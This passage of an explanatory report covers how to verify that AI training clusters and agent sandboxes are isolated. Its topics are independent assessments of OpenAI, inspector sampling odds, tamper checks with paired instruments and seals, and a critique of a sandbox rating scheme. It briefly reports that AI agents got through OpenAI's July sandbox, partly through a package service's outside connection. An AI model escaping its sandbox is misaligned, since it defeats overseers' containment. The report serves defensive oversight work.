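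In November 2026, OpenAI announced longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks as examining the models' behaviour, their training and the monitoring. None of these tasks tests whether the training environment is cut off from the internet, so the October claim may stay unverified even if all four assessments go well.

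Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to terms that in many cases let OpenAI approve the research teams' members and choose which staff they speak to. Apollo's terms, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are better than that criticism might suggest. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

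The terms of an isolation test must also let the inspector choose what to inspect and when. If five of the cluster's 400 servers had a stray connection, an inspector who checked 40 at random would have a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Checking 200 would raise this to 97 per cent. Both figures assume random selection, so neither applies if the developer picks the servers.

### Letting an inspector in safely

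An inspector who tests an isolated network by plugging in a laptop breaks its isolation, and the laptop may carry malicious software in and data out. A device that reports to the inspector's office over the internet would be worse because it would keep the network connected after the inspector left.

Inspectors can do much of the testing without connecting anything to the system. They can trace cables by eye, measure radio signals from the corridor, and watch the site's staff type commands that the inspectors request. They can take their notes out on paper after both sides have read them.

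When an inspector does need a computer, it should belong to the site and stay there. METR and Redwood's researchers worked on devices that OpenAI issued and that never left the building. This protects the company, but the inspector has to trust a machine that the company could have altered. One remedy is to buy two identical instruments from an ordinary shop. The inspector picks one at random to use on site, where it remains, and takes the other, unused, to a laboratory to check for tampering. The laboratory would receive an altered instrument half the time if the company had altered one, and every time if it had altered both.

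Numbered seals can help an inspector detect connections made between visits. The inspector puts a seal on each unused socket and cabinet door, photographs it, and returns without notice to compare it with the photograph. If somebody connects a cable overnight and removes it before the inspector returns, the seal will still be broken. A careful intruder might copy a seal, so its surface should have a random pattern that is hard to reproduce.

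### Rating scales for sandboxes

The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, the March 2026 scheme that rates each limit from 0 to 4, comes closest to a published score that a buyer could use in place of some of this testing. It scores seven layers of a sandbox separately, including files, network access, passwords and record-keeping. Data theft counts as addressed if the file, network and password layers each score at least 2.

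That threshold looks too low. TechRadar tried to score OpenAI's July sandbox from public information and gave its network layer about a 2, yet the agents got through it. TechRadar could not score most of the other layers with confidence because OpenAI had not disclosed enough about them.

The scheme's rule for combining products is also doubtful. A buyer who combines several takes the highest score in each layer, but an added product can bring its own connection to the outside, as the package service did in July. The scheme also does not cover what happens after a sandbox fails or how quickly a warning reaches a person, so a sandbox could score well and still fail the timed stop.

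Buyers can use the seven layers as a list of questions for a supplier. The scheme also comes with a program that checks a real sandbox against its claimed scores, and buyers should run it on their own installation rather than rely on the published scores.
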